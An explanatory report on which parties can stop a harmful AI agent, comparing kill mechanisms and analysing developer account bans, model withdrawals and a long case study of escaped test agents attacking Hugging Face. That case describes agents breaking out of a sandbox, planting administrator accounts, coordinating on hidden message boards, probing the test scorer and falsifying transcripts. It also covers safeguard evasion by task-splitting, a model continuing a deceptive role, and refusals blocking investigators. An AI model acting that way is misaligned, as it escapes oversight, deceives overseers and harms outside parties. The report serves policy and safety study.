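# Which party in the AI supply chain can stop an agent's harmful conduct

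## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what would it take to stop one?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database. For example, an agent can cancel a customer's order, while a chatbot only explains how to do it. An agent's mistakes therefore take effect before anyone has reviewed them, and someone then has to stop the agent.

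Several parties could usually try to stop an AI agent from causing harm. One company trained the model, another built the agent on it, and a third gave the agent a task and the passwords to carry it out. The agent may harm people who have dealt with none of these companies.

An AI agent is distinct from its model, and the difference affects how it can be stopped. A model produces only text. If the text amounts to a request to send an email, an ordinary program with access to the email account sends it. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how law halts dangerous machines, Perez concludes that people can stop the program by conventional means, such as closing its account or cutting its connection, whatever the model produces. Who can do this depends on how the agent was put together.

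### The parties

In a hypothetical case, an online furniture shop gets too many emails about deliveries, so it subscribes to a customer-service agent that can look up, change and cancel orders.

The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model. In this case it also runs the model on its own servers, which makes it a *hosted model*. The agent reaches the model through an API, a connection that the developer can cut. With an *open-weight model*, anyone with enough hardware can download the trained parameters and run a copy, so the developer has no connection to cut. A *fine-tuner* may then have trained the model further on old customer-service exchanges. The *deployer* is the software company that built the agent and sells it to shops. The furniture shop is the *end user*. It gives the agent its task and its *credentials*, the passwords and digital keys that let the agent into the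 order system. Everyone else is an *outside party*, including the customer whose sofa never arrives, the company whose software holds the shop's order book, and the hosting company whose servers run the agent.

One organisation can hold several of these roles, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) notes in a discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026). A developer that sells its own shopping agent to the public is also the deployer. A shop that downloads a model, trains it on its own emails and builds its own agent is the fine-tuner, deployer and end user, so it has no other party to turn to when things go wrong.

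When the roles are split among several parties, the knowledge is split too. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a chain in which developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know their own use best but may never hear of the weaknesses. No single party sees or controls the whole system.

The EU's AI Act calls the maker of an AI system its "provider" and a business that uses the system its "deployer", so the software company in the furniture case is a provider and the shop is a deployer. Reed and colleagues call this usage unhelpful because it leaves no name for the company in the middle that adapts a model for a particular purpose. In what follows, "deployer" always means that middle company, not the business that uses the system.

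Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, a company that puts its own name on a system, or substantially modifies it, is treated as the provider and takes over the provider's duties. The company that trained the model may still be running it. Perez observes that this can shift the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system.

### Control, stopping ability and compensation

Three tests apply to each party. *Control* is the power to shape what an agent can do and tends to do, and a party exercises most of it before any harm occurs. *Stopping ability* is the power to end harm already under way. The *compensation test* is whether a victim has a legal claim against the party and whether the party has the money or insurance to pay.

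A party can pass one test and fail the others. The hosting company in the furniture case can switch off the server, although it did not help design the agent. The shop can withdraw the agent's password in a minute but may be too poor to compensate anyone. The developer shaped the model's behaviour more than anyone else did but has never seen the shop's order book. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes that liability should follow control. Such a rule could still make a party liable that is unable to stop the agent.

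The fullest inventory of who has control comes from IMDA, which convened more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community from government, universities, law firms and industry. They listed nine kinds of actor as an aid to discussion, not as a final position. The list divides the supply chain more finely than the roles above, and it uses "deployer" for the business that puts an agent to work. "Orchestration" means the software that coordinates an agent's steps and tools.

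| Actor, in IMDA's terms | Nearest role in the furniture case | What it controls | What it does not control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Developer | Model design, training data, safety tests, limits on output and permitted uses | How others use, prompt or fine-tune the model, although it can cut off API access |
| Tooling provider | The order-software company | How the tool works, who has access, how many requests it accepts | When the agent calls the tool, and in what context |
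| Platform provider | Supplier of an agent-building kit | Terms of use, choice of models and apps on offer, platform security | What agent the customer builds, and its use |
| Orchestration provider | Supplier to the deployer | How tasks pass between models and tools, default safeguards | The workflow, tools and data sources the customer chooses |
| Orchestration operator | Whoever runs the agent day to day | Settings, approvals, logs, pausing and rolling back workflows | The model's underlying behaviour |
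| System provider | Deployer | The agent's design, standing instructions, tools, approval features | How the business uses the agent, and the quality of its data |
| Deployer | The shop, as end user | Permissions, extra safeguards, human oversight | Design flaws, failures of other companies' tools |
| End user | The shop's employee | Instructions, monitoring, approval of proposed actions | Design flaws, failures of other companies' tools |
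| Affected third party | The customer | Little: it can challenge a decision or seek a remedy | Every decision in the supply chain |

Nearly all of these controls shape an agent beforehand, and only two entries mention halting one. The orchestration operator can pause a workflow and roll it back. The model developer can cut off API access, but IMDA mentions this in the column of things the developer does not control, as an exception to the developer's ignorance of how customers use the model. A developer cannot cut off someone running downloaded weights, and IMDA notes that the exception does not apply to models available for download.

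The bottom row probably understates what outsiders can do, because a target with its own security staff is in a very different position from a customer waiting for a sofa. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself. By Perez's account, OpenAI did not trace the intrusion to its own agents until four days later.

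### Noticing, tracing and having the authority

Stopping an agent takes five steps: noticing the harm, tracing it to an agent and an account, having the authority to act, acting, and confirming that the agent has stopped.

A faulty agent can be hard to notice because each thing it does may look normal. Shops cancel orders every day, so if the furniture agent misreads "where is my order?" as a request to cancel, the mistake shows only in the total number of cancellations. Perez counts this among the ways stops fail, because an assistant can drift from its task one reasonable step at a time without any one step justifying intervention. Each customer sees only their own missing order, but the shop might see the pattern in its sales figures, and the deployer might see it in its logs, sooner if several shops have the same problem.

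Tracing means finding out which agent caused the harm and through which account. Interface names two obstacles. One is the "many hands" problem. So many parties contribute to an agent that it is hard to show whose act or omission caused the harm, and agents that delegate work to other agents add more parties. The other is invisibility, since people often cannot tell that they are dealing with an agent. If the furniture agent logs in with an employee's password, the order-software company sees an employee cancelling orders. Giving the agent a separate credential would remove most of that difficulty. Tracing the harm back to the developer matters for compensation, but it is not always necessary for stopping the agent. Hugging Face, for example, shut out its attackers without knowing whose they were.

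Authority is the right to order a stop. The shop may switch off its own agent but may not order the developer to switch off a model. The shop employee who notices the problem at night may not have permission to touch the system. The AI Act addresses authority only for high-risk systems. The provider must build in a way to interrupt the system, and the business using it must suspend use when it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Perez points out that no public authority has the power to operate the built-in stop. A furniture shop's order agent would ordinarily fall outside the high-risk category, so authority would depend on contracts and on who holds the passwords.

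Perez had two language models classify 1,400 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central to the harm. In 972 of these, nothing stopped the system while the harm was occurring. In 340 of those 972, someone had a means of stopping it but did not use it. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but something needed to do so was missing. In 506 of these, that was legal or institutional authority.

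The balance reversed for the systems that Perez classed as agentic, with the technical means missing in 30 of 35 cases. Only six of those 30 were software agents and 23 were vehicles and robots, which limits what the finding shows about software agents. The catalogue also records things that went wrong, so it is less likely to include a harm that somebody stopped quietly. The figures are good evidence that people often fail to stop harmful AI systems, but we can infer little from them about an agent in an order system.

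### The means of stopping

Perez maps six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model's output, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs its program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the electricity supply. Cutting the power to a data centre is unnecessary to save some sofa orders, and could corrupt the logs needed to work out what happened. There are five practical ways to stop an everyday agent. The speeds below are rough inferences from how each mechanism works, and exclude the time before someone with authority decides to act.

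| Means | Who holds it | How fast | What it misses | Innocent users it hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the running program | Deployer; also the end user, if it has a stop control or runs the program itself | Seconds to minutes | Queued jobs, helper agents on other machines, a restart elsewhere | Other customers served by the same program |
| Cut access to the model | Developer or cloud company that hosts the model; the deployer for its own agents | Seconds to minutes for one customer's key | Instructions already issued, a switch to another model, any downloaded copy | All the deployer's customers, if they share a key |
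| Revoke credentials | The service that issued them; often the account holder | Minutes, or longer where a service remembers old permissions | Further credentials created from the first, work already accepted | People and programs using the same credential |
| Block the agent at the target | The website or service on which the agent acts | Seconds to minutes, once the target can recognise the agent | Other targets, a return through another account or address | Legitimate users who share the account or address |
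| Remove its hosting | Hosting or cloud company | Minutes, but far longer if the host first investigates a complaint | Copies on other hosts, effects elsewhere | Other services on the same server or account |

Automatic systems can be much faster. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a statement by the chipmaker NVIDIA that its monitoring hardware can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. That figure comes from the vendor, and it concerns agents that cross a boundary set in advance. The furniture agent stays within its boundary when it cancels the wrong orders, because it has permission to cancel orders.

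The disruption shown in the last column tends to grow with the distance between the party and the harm. When the shop withdraws one password, the disruption stays within the shop, but when the developer cuts the deployer's key, every shop that uses the agent loses its service desk. A party that cannot tell the harmful use from the rest has to stop all use or none. Perez recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic withdrew two models from all users after a US government order to bar foreign nationals, because it could not sort users by nationality.

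The same problem arises on a small scale. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, consider a helper program that works for two clients at once. Deleting the helper to stop one client's agent destroys the other client's valid work, but leaving it running may let it keep using the first client's cancelled authority. They propose letting the helper continue only after a recorded switch to permissions that come from the second client alone.

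### Confirming that the agent has stopped

Someone who presses "cancel" and sees the word "cancelled" can't be sure that all of an agent's work has stopped. According to Zhu and Wang, an acknowledged cancellation proves only that a system received the request or tried to carry it out. The end of a program proves only that this one program has ended, and a revoked credential proves only that its issuer no longer accepts it. All three can happen while a job the agent queued ten minutes earlier is still waiting to run.

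Zhu and Wang tested this with small simulated cases. When the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority behind it, an action already scheduled still went through. It failed only when the receiving service also had what they call a fence, a check that refuses anything arriving under the old authority. Stopping an agent may therefore depend on the service it is acting on, even when the end user or deployer has taken every other step. If the service offers no way to check the outcome, Zhu and Wang would record it as indeterminate, and they would not change that to a success just because time had passed.

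In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents and found none in which pausing, cancelling or timing out a run reliably prevented further actions. Stopping is harder still when agents hand work to other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a full stop may then require action on each of them.

### Reversal, and what each minute costs

A confirmed stop, wherever in the system it happens, does not undo harm the agent has already done through messages sent, payments cleared or records changed. *Reversal* is a separate task, and often a different party has the means to do it. The furniture shop can stop its agent by withdrawing a password, but to restore the orders it may need the order-software company's records, a supplier willing to reinstate a delivery, and customers who have not yet bought a sofa elsewhere.

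Some invented numbers show how the pieces fit together. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels 20 orders a minute. The shop takes 15 minutes to notice, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to do it. It has only one agent, so tracing takes no time. The harm runs for 30 minutes and the agent cancels 600 orders. If the shop can restore 80% of them, 120 stay lost. In general:

orders lost for good = orders per minute × (minutes to notice + decide + act) × share that nobody can restore

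Changing one quantity at a time gives the following.

| Change | Orders cancelled | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 120 |
| Notice in 7.5 minutes instead of 15 | 450 | 90 |
| Decide in 5 minutes instead of 10 | 500 | 100 |
| Act instantly | 500 | 100 |
| Restore 90% instead of 80% | 600 | 60 |
| Queued jobs run for 10 minutes after the "stop" | 800 | 160 |

Halving the time to notice saves 150 orders from cancellation. An off switch that works instantly saves 100, because 25 of the 30 minutes pass before anyone presses it. On these numbers, a party with a good view of the order book and a slower switch would do more good than one with an instant switch and no view of the order book. Better restoration saves more orders than any gain in speed in the table, and a stop that nobody confirmed can cause more cancellations than instant action prevents.

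The calculation assumes that harm accumulates steadily and that the restorable share stays fixed. That share probably falls over time, as customers give up and stock goes to other buyers, so noticing the harm early is worth more than the table shows. Some harm happens all at once, as when an agent deletes a whole database with one command. The only useful measures against this are to withhold the permission beforehand or to keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.

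## Can the developer of a hosted model stop a customer's agent?

The developer of a hosted model can cut off a customer's agent within minutes, because the agent needs a reply from the developer's servers before it can plan its next step. The developer has more trouble knowing when to do so. In several published cases from 2025 and 2026, developers acted only after the customer had done damage, and some customers carried on with another account or model.

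A developer can take four measures. The times below combine documented cases with inferences from how each measure works.

| Measure | What the developer must see first | How long it takes | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a single request | Something suspect in that request | Seconds | Anyone whose honest request looks the same |
| Limit or suspend an account | Usually a pattern across many requests, and which accounts belong together | Minutes to carry out, but days or weeks to establish the facts | Everyone who shares the account or its key |
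| Restrict a capability for everyone | A kind of misuse that recurs, or a dangerous ability found in testing | Probably weeks or months if the developer has to build a new filter | Honest users of that capability |
| Withdraw the model | A danger that narrower measures cannot contain, or a government order | Hours | Every customer |

### Refusing a request

Refusal is the only measure that can prevent a particular harmful step before anyone has investigated the customer. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and runs classifiers, which are programs that check the text going in and out and block text they flag as dangerous. Both work without a human decision. But a refusal stops only one request, and the person behind it can go elsewhere.

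OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a covert campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account and found matching posts online, nearly all of them with tiny audiences. The social media platforms probably did more than OpenAI to hinder the campaign. By the user's own count, they removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days.

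Refusals can also obstruct people trying to stop an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 intrusion into its systems, its staff first tried to analyse the attackers' activity log with hosted models. The log held more than 17,000 events, including real attack commands, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

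Hugging Face adds that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises other companies to have a model of their own ready before an incident. A company without the hardware or staff to run one would have lost more time. An attacker and an investigator can submit the same text, so a filter that checks only the text can't block one and allow the other, and the developer also needs to know who is asking.

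### The 2025 espionage campaign

If refusals fail, the developer can suspend the account. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one serious case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected an operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had built an attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps.

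Claude's training against harmful requests did not prevent this. The operators posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing defences, and they split the attacks into small technical tasks that each looked harmless. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. At its peak the system was sending several requests a second, far more than a person could.

Anthropic then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them. It also notified affected organisations and the authorities. It has not said when it banned each account or how long the campaign had run before anyone noticed, so the total delay is unknown.

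In one example from the report, Claude took two to six hours to collect and sort data from a victim's database, and a human operator then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Even at the slowest of those speeds, an account still active on the tenth day would have had time for more than 35 such jobs in a row, though Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude also sometimes hampered the operators by inventing findings or reporting passwords that did not work.

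The bans ended the group's use of those accounts and the work Claude had been doing through them. They did not recover the data the group had already taken. Anthropic also found evidence that the group had given other teams its access to some victims' systems, and those teams would not need Claude to use it. Closing off that access was up to the victims, so Anthropic's warnings to them were an important part of the response. Most of the attack tools were ordinary open-source programs, so the group could have continued by hand or with another company's model. Anthropic could not have seen this, because it sees only what people do with Claude.

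Anthropic was also relatively well placed to intervene because it both developed and deployed Claude Code, the agent at the centre of the operation. A developer that supplies only the model for another company's agent will often know less about who is using the agent and why.

### Customers who return, and thieves who were never customers

Bans are routine. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and these were only a subset of its bans in that period. This count does not show how long a ban keeps someone out.

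In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The operator had also built a mechanism that sent requests to a competitor's model if Claude would refuse them. Anthropic shared its findings with other affected AI companies, which is probably the best available response to this rerouting, since no developer can suspend an account at another company.

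Some customers prepare for bans. A man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake political news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes software that pools accounts with several developers, and scripts that automatically register new paid accounts and immediately cancel them. Google also analysed a malicious phone app that uses Gemini to choose which buttons to press on a victim's phone. Google disabled the assets behind the app, but its operators had designed it so they could remotely send it a new Gemini API key. Cutting off one key would stop such an agent only until they sent another.

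Misuse through stolen keys is even harder to stop, because the developer sees the activity under an honest customer's name. In one set of cases in Anthropic's 2026 report, criminals stole a victim's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A break-in could take them as little as three hours, so they had time for many. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys, mixing malicious requests with those of the keys' owners. The activist got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets.

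If thieves stole the key of the deployer that built the furniture shop's agent, the developer could cancel the key to shut them out, but this would also cut off every shop that the deployer serves. If the developer phoned the deployer first, the deployer could switch to a new key before the old one was cancelled, but the thieves would have access for longer. The choice would be easier if each shop had its own key, because the developer could cancel the stolen one without cutting off the other shops.

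### What a developer can see

A developer can often see an agent's requests but not their effects. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. Over two weeks the profiles had exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. The studio charged these people for messages and had told them that everyone on the apps was human. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued to play its role.

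The furniture agent poses a different problem because the developer has no particular reason to look for its error. The customer's email and the mistaken cancellation both pass through the developer's servers, where a careful reader could spot the mistake, but the developer's filters search for things like cyberattacks and weapons work, not wrongly cancelled orders. The developer also agrees to keep no record of some customers' requests, and the operator of the virus-research platform used such a service to hide its content. The shop is much better placed to notice the error because it can compare cancellations with complaints.

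For some harms, the developer sees more than anyone else, and sooner. People use models to plan influence campaigns and write the material before they publish anything, so a developer can find a campaign before social media companies encounter it. Anthropic says it stopped a network of about 70 fake news sites before the sites had built a real audience. Developers can't see what happens after a campaign goes live, so they rely on public reporting and other companies for that. Investigations sometimes begin with outsiders, as when a tip from a group that tracks Russia's Wagner mercenaries led Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

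These cases were reported by developers, who can report only what they caught. Nearly all involve customers who meant to do harm. A developer's ability to stop an agent matters most in such cases, because these customers will not stop their own agents. A customer whose agent causes harm by accident wants to stop it, and can do so sooner than a developer that has not yet heard of the problem.

### Restricting a capability or withdrawing a model

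A developer that cannot identify the harmful accounts can make the model less useful to every account. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with filters that block a wide range of biology requests, including some for legitimate research. The filters had some effect: one researcher planning work on more dangerous forms of bird flu used only Anthropic's weakest models, where the filters did not apply, and Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that was harvesting answers to train its own models, gave up on getting hacking skills out of Fable and moved to an older Claude model and a rival's best model, where they thought the safeguards were weaker.

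Such filters work less well when the same request can be harmful or useful. Anthropic's classifiers let through most of the work of two researchers redesigning toxins, because the same methods can produce painkillers. Anthropic concludes that it can safely offer its most advanced biology capabilities only to users it has vetted. Vetting might also have spared Hugging Face's investigators, if they had registered before the attack.

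A developer can quickly withdraw a model from all its customers. At 5:21 pm on a Friday in June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals. It announced the same day that it had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it cut access to powerful AI models*.

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order after the government learned of a way around the model's safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (2026). *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), citing other media, traces the concern to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who reportedly told officials the day before that Amazon researchers had got the model to give restricted information about cyberattacks. The order was therefore prompted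 by a weakness in the model and a fear of who might exploit it, not by an agent already causing harm.

Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Some of the customers cut off were security companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across that industry, just as such models were starting to change how companies find and fix software flaws. Access had returned by September, when Anthropic described Fable as its best generally available model. Withdrawing a model would be far too broad a way to stop one customer's agent. It makes sense only if the model itself is dangerous and the developer cannot fix it while it stays in use.

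### What the law requires

A developer's authority over individual accounts comes mainly from its contract with the customer. In the cases above, Anthropic banned accounts for breaking its usage policy or its rules on where it offers Claude, and it did not need a court order.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission may request that the developer of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first, and if the developer of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme of the available measures. Although the Act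 calls this a request, Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to comply. But Article 93 sets no deadline and does not mention individual customers, so it could take a dangerous model off the market but would be of little use for stopping one customer's agent while it is causing harm.

The main US state laws require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers 72 hours to report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither law requires a developer to cut off a harmful customer or lets the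 state order a model's withdrawal. However, SB 53 penalises large developers that break their own published frameworks, so a company that promised in its framework to suspend dangerous accounts could be penalised for not doing so.

SB 53 is also aimed at catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If the law had applied in September 2025, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the espionage campaign.

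## How quickly have developers stopped agents they ran themselves?

A developer that runs its own agent needs nobody's permission to stop it, since it has no customer to consult and controls the model, the servers, the logs and the agent's credentials. But when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took 23 days from its first alert to stop them for good. Hugging Face, which had no access to OpenAI's machines, shut the agents out of its own systems in about two and a half days. In other incidents that summer, the agent had finished before its developer noticed anything.

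### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measure how well a model can break into software. It had switched off safeguards that its public models have, to find the limits of the models' ability. The agents escaped the test environment, and hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and a research prototype that it never intended to release. The prototype drove most of the attack.

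The timeline below draws on OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and Hugging Face's own accounts. Times are in UTC unless stated otherwise.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the run need not be stopped | |
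| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over a shared software service, and shut that service down | |
| 7 July | Tests resume with a rebuilt service | |
| 11–13 July | Nobody notices the attack | Agents break into production systems, the live systems behind the site; staff cut them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
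| 19 July | A monitoring tool raises a new alert at 12:03; staff begin stopping the test runs at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Blocks the test completely and finds the link to Hugging Face | Confirms matching evidence |
| 21 July | Says publicly that its models were responsible | |
| 23–29 July | Shuts down the research model and its relatives | |

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The agents spent the first two days mainly preparing. They took 7,677 of the actions (44%) on 11 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026). They ran their own commands on 41 production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

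The damage was narrow for such a deep intrusion. The agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, which seem to be connected with the tests. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*) that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it ran the command as a simulation. The agents' goals therefore limited the damage more than anyone's speed in stopping them did.

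### Where the 23 days went

Eight of the 23 days passed between the first alert and the shutdown of the compromised service. On 27 June, staff noticed unusual activity, traced it to a particular test and had the authority to end it, but advised against doing so. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice in its report. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so an agent probing a network could look like a test going well.

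Another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier. But in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. OpenAI accepts that some of the early warning signs could have led it to respond sooner.

Over the next two days, staff partly stopped the agents. The agents had overloaded the shared service until it failed, and the outage led staff to discover the takeover. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weakness they had found. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that the researchers did this without knowing the board existed, although OpenAI's responders had come across it on 27 June.

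OpenAI then restarted the tests, but the repair did not hold for long. It had closed one route, and the agents looked for another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), found agents running from about 21:00 on 7 July. OpenAI dates their first successful contact with the internet to 00:06 the next morning, about three hours later. By the end of that day, the agents had new message boards.

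The remaining 13 days ran from the restart to the full block on 20 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test to what the agents were doing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The alert came on 19 July, six days after the production compromise ended on 13 July. In between, OpenAI read about the attack in Hugging Face's public disclosure and contacted the company as a worried customer.

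The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, not Hugging Face. Agents had begun breaking into those systems, and the tool detected unusual activity there. If the agents had attacked only outsiders, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice.

OpenAI began stopping the runs on the evening of 19 July, the day before it discovered their connection to Hugging Face. Its staff had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and asked Hugging Face for help revoking them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked credentials from that set because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

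On 19 July, OpenAI stopped the first runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets at 14:43, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. They gained control of an underlying machine at 15:59, and at 16:48 one of them created an administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. OpenAI had every means of stopping the agents, but it lost control of more of its systems while it was working out what was happening.

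Weekend timing may have slowed the responses. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came on a Saturday and a Sunday, and the agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend. Neither company blames weekend staffing, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

### What Hugging Face ended, and what only OpenAI could end

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access to its own systems by closing the weaknesses they had used, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking stolen credentials. It also contacted Modal, a cloud computing company, to have the agents locked out of a customer's program they had been using as a base. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's production systems came at 04:38 on 11 July and the last recorded action at 14:14 on 13 July, so the intrusion lasted about 58 hours.

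Hugging Face could have caught the attack sooner. Several of its security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. According to noze, the company acknowledges this in its technical report. An AI system that sorts and connects security warnings eventually exposed the intrusion. Hosted models refused to help analyse the attack, so Hugging Face's staff had to do it without them.

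None of this stopped the agents, which were still running on OpenAI's servers. Wijk and colleagues could read some of the agents' reasoning as they lost access. One agent decided that Hugging Face's service was probably overloaded and chose to wait for it to recover. Another considered creating a new credential to replace the one that no longer worked. The agents had also used accounts at other companies, and OpenAI eventually counted four accounts on four services. Hugging Face had no control over those accounts, and only OpenAI could end all the runs that were using them.

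Many of the runs ended before either company intervened. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unidentified external process probably stopped them, since the agents had not been discussing an approaching limit on their budgets. OpenAI was unaware of the attack at the time, so this was probably not an attempt to stop it. Hugging Face's log still shows about 5,000 actions for 12 and 13 July, though some came before the cut-off. This apparent accident may have weakened the attack more than any decision OpenAI made during it.

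Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had gone on to attack Hugging Face.

The investigators found that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but they could already produce those. Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in regardless, so a developer could not have counted on the models' own judgement to end it.

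Some agents also researched how to falsify the record of their own actions, which matters for any developer that uses such records to decide when to step in. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its own monitors read.

The review does not answer the central question about OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI set the period that the investigators examined, and its own detection and response were outside their scope. They also did not verify its technical report. The account of the 27 June decision and the days that followed therefore comes only from OpenAI, although the dates are unflattering to the company and Hugging Face's records support the part about the attack.

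### Making sure that the agents had stopped

Stopping the agents took more than blocking the test on 20 July. In the first hours of that day, responders ended six programs the agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. Any surviving account could have let a later agent back in. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model had already used key material left over from the earlier attack to make themselves administrators again.

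OpenAI then turned to the research model. By 23 July staff reported that all work involving its family of models had shut down, and they locked away the trained parameters. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after the earlier stop and 32 days after the first alert, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic on servers that OpenAI controlled. There is no sign that this version was doing harm.

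### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI replies that it would have caught the attack if the agents had been running with its customer safeguards, whose filters would have flagged the hacking work as unsafe. In a rerun with the standing instructions and surrounding software of Codex, its coding agent, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also tried an automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's risky steps before the agent takes them. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

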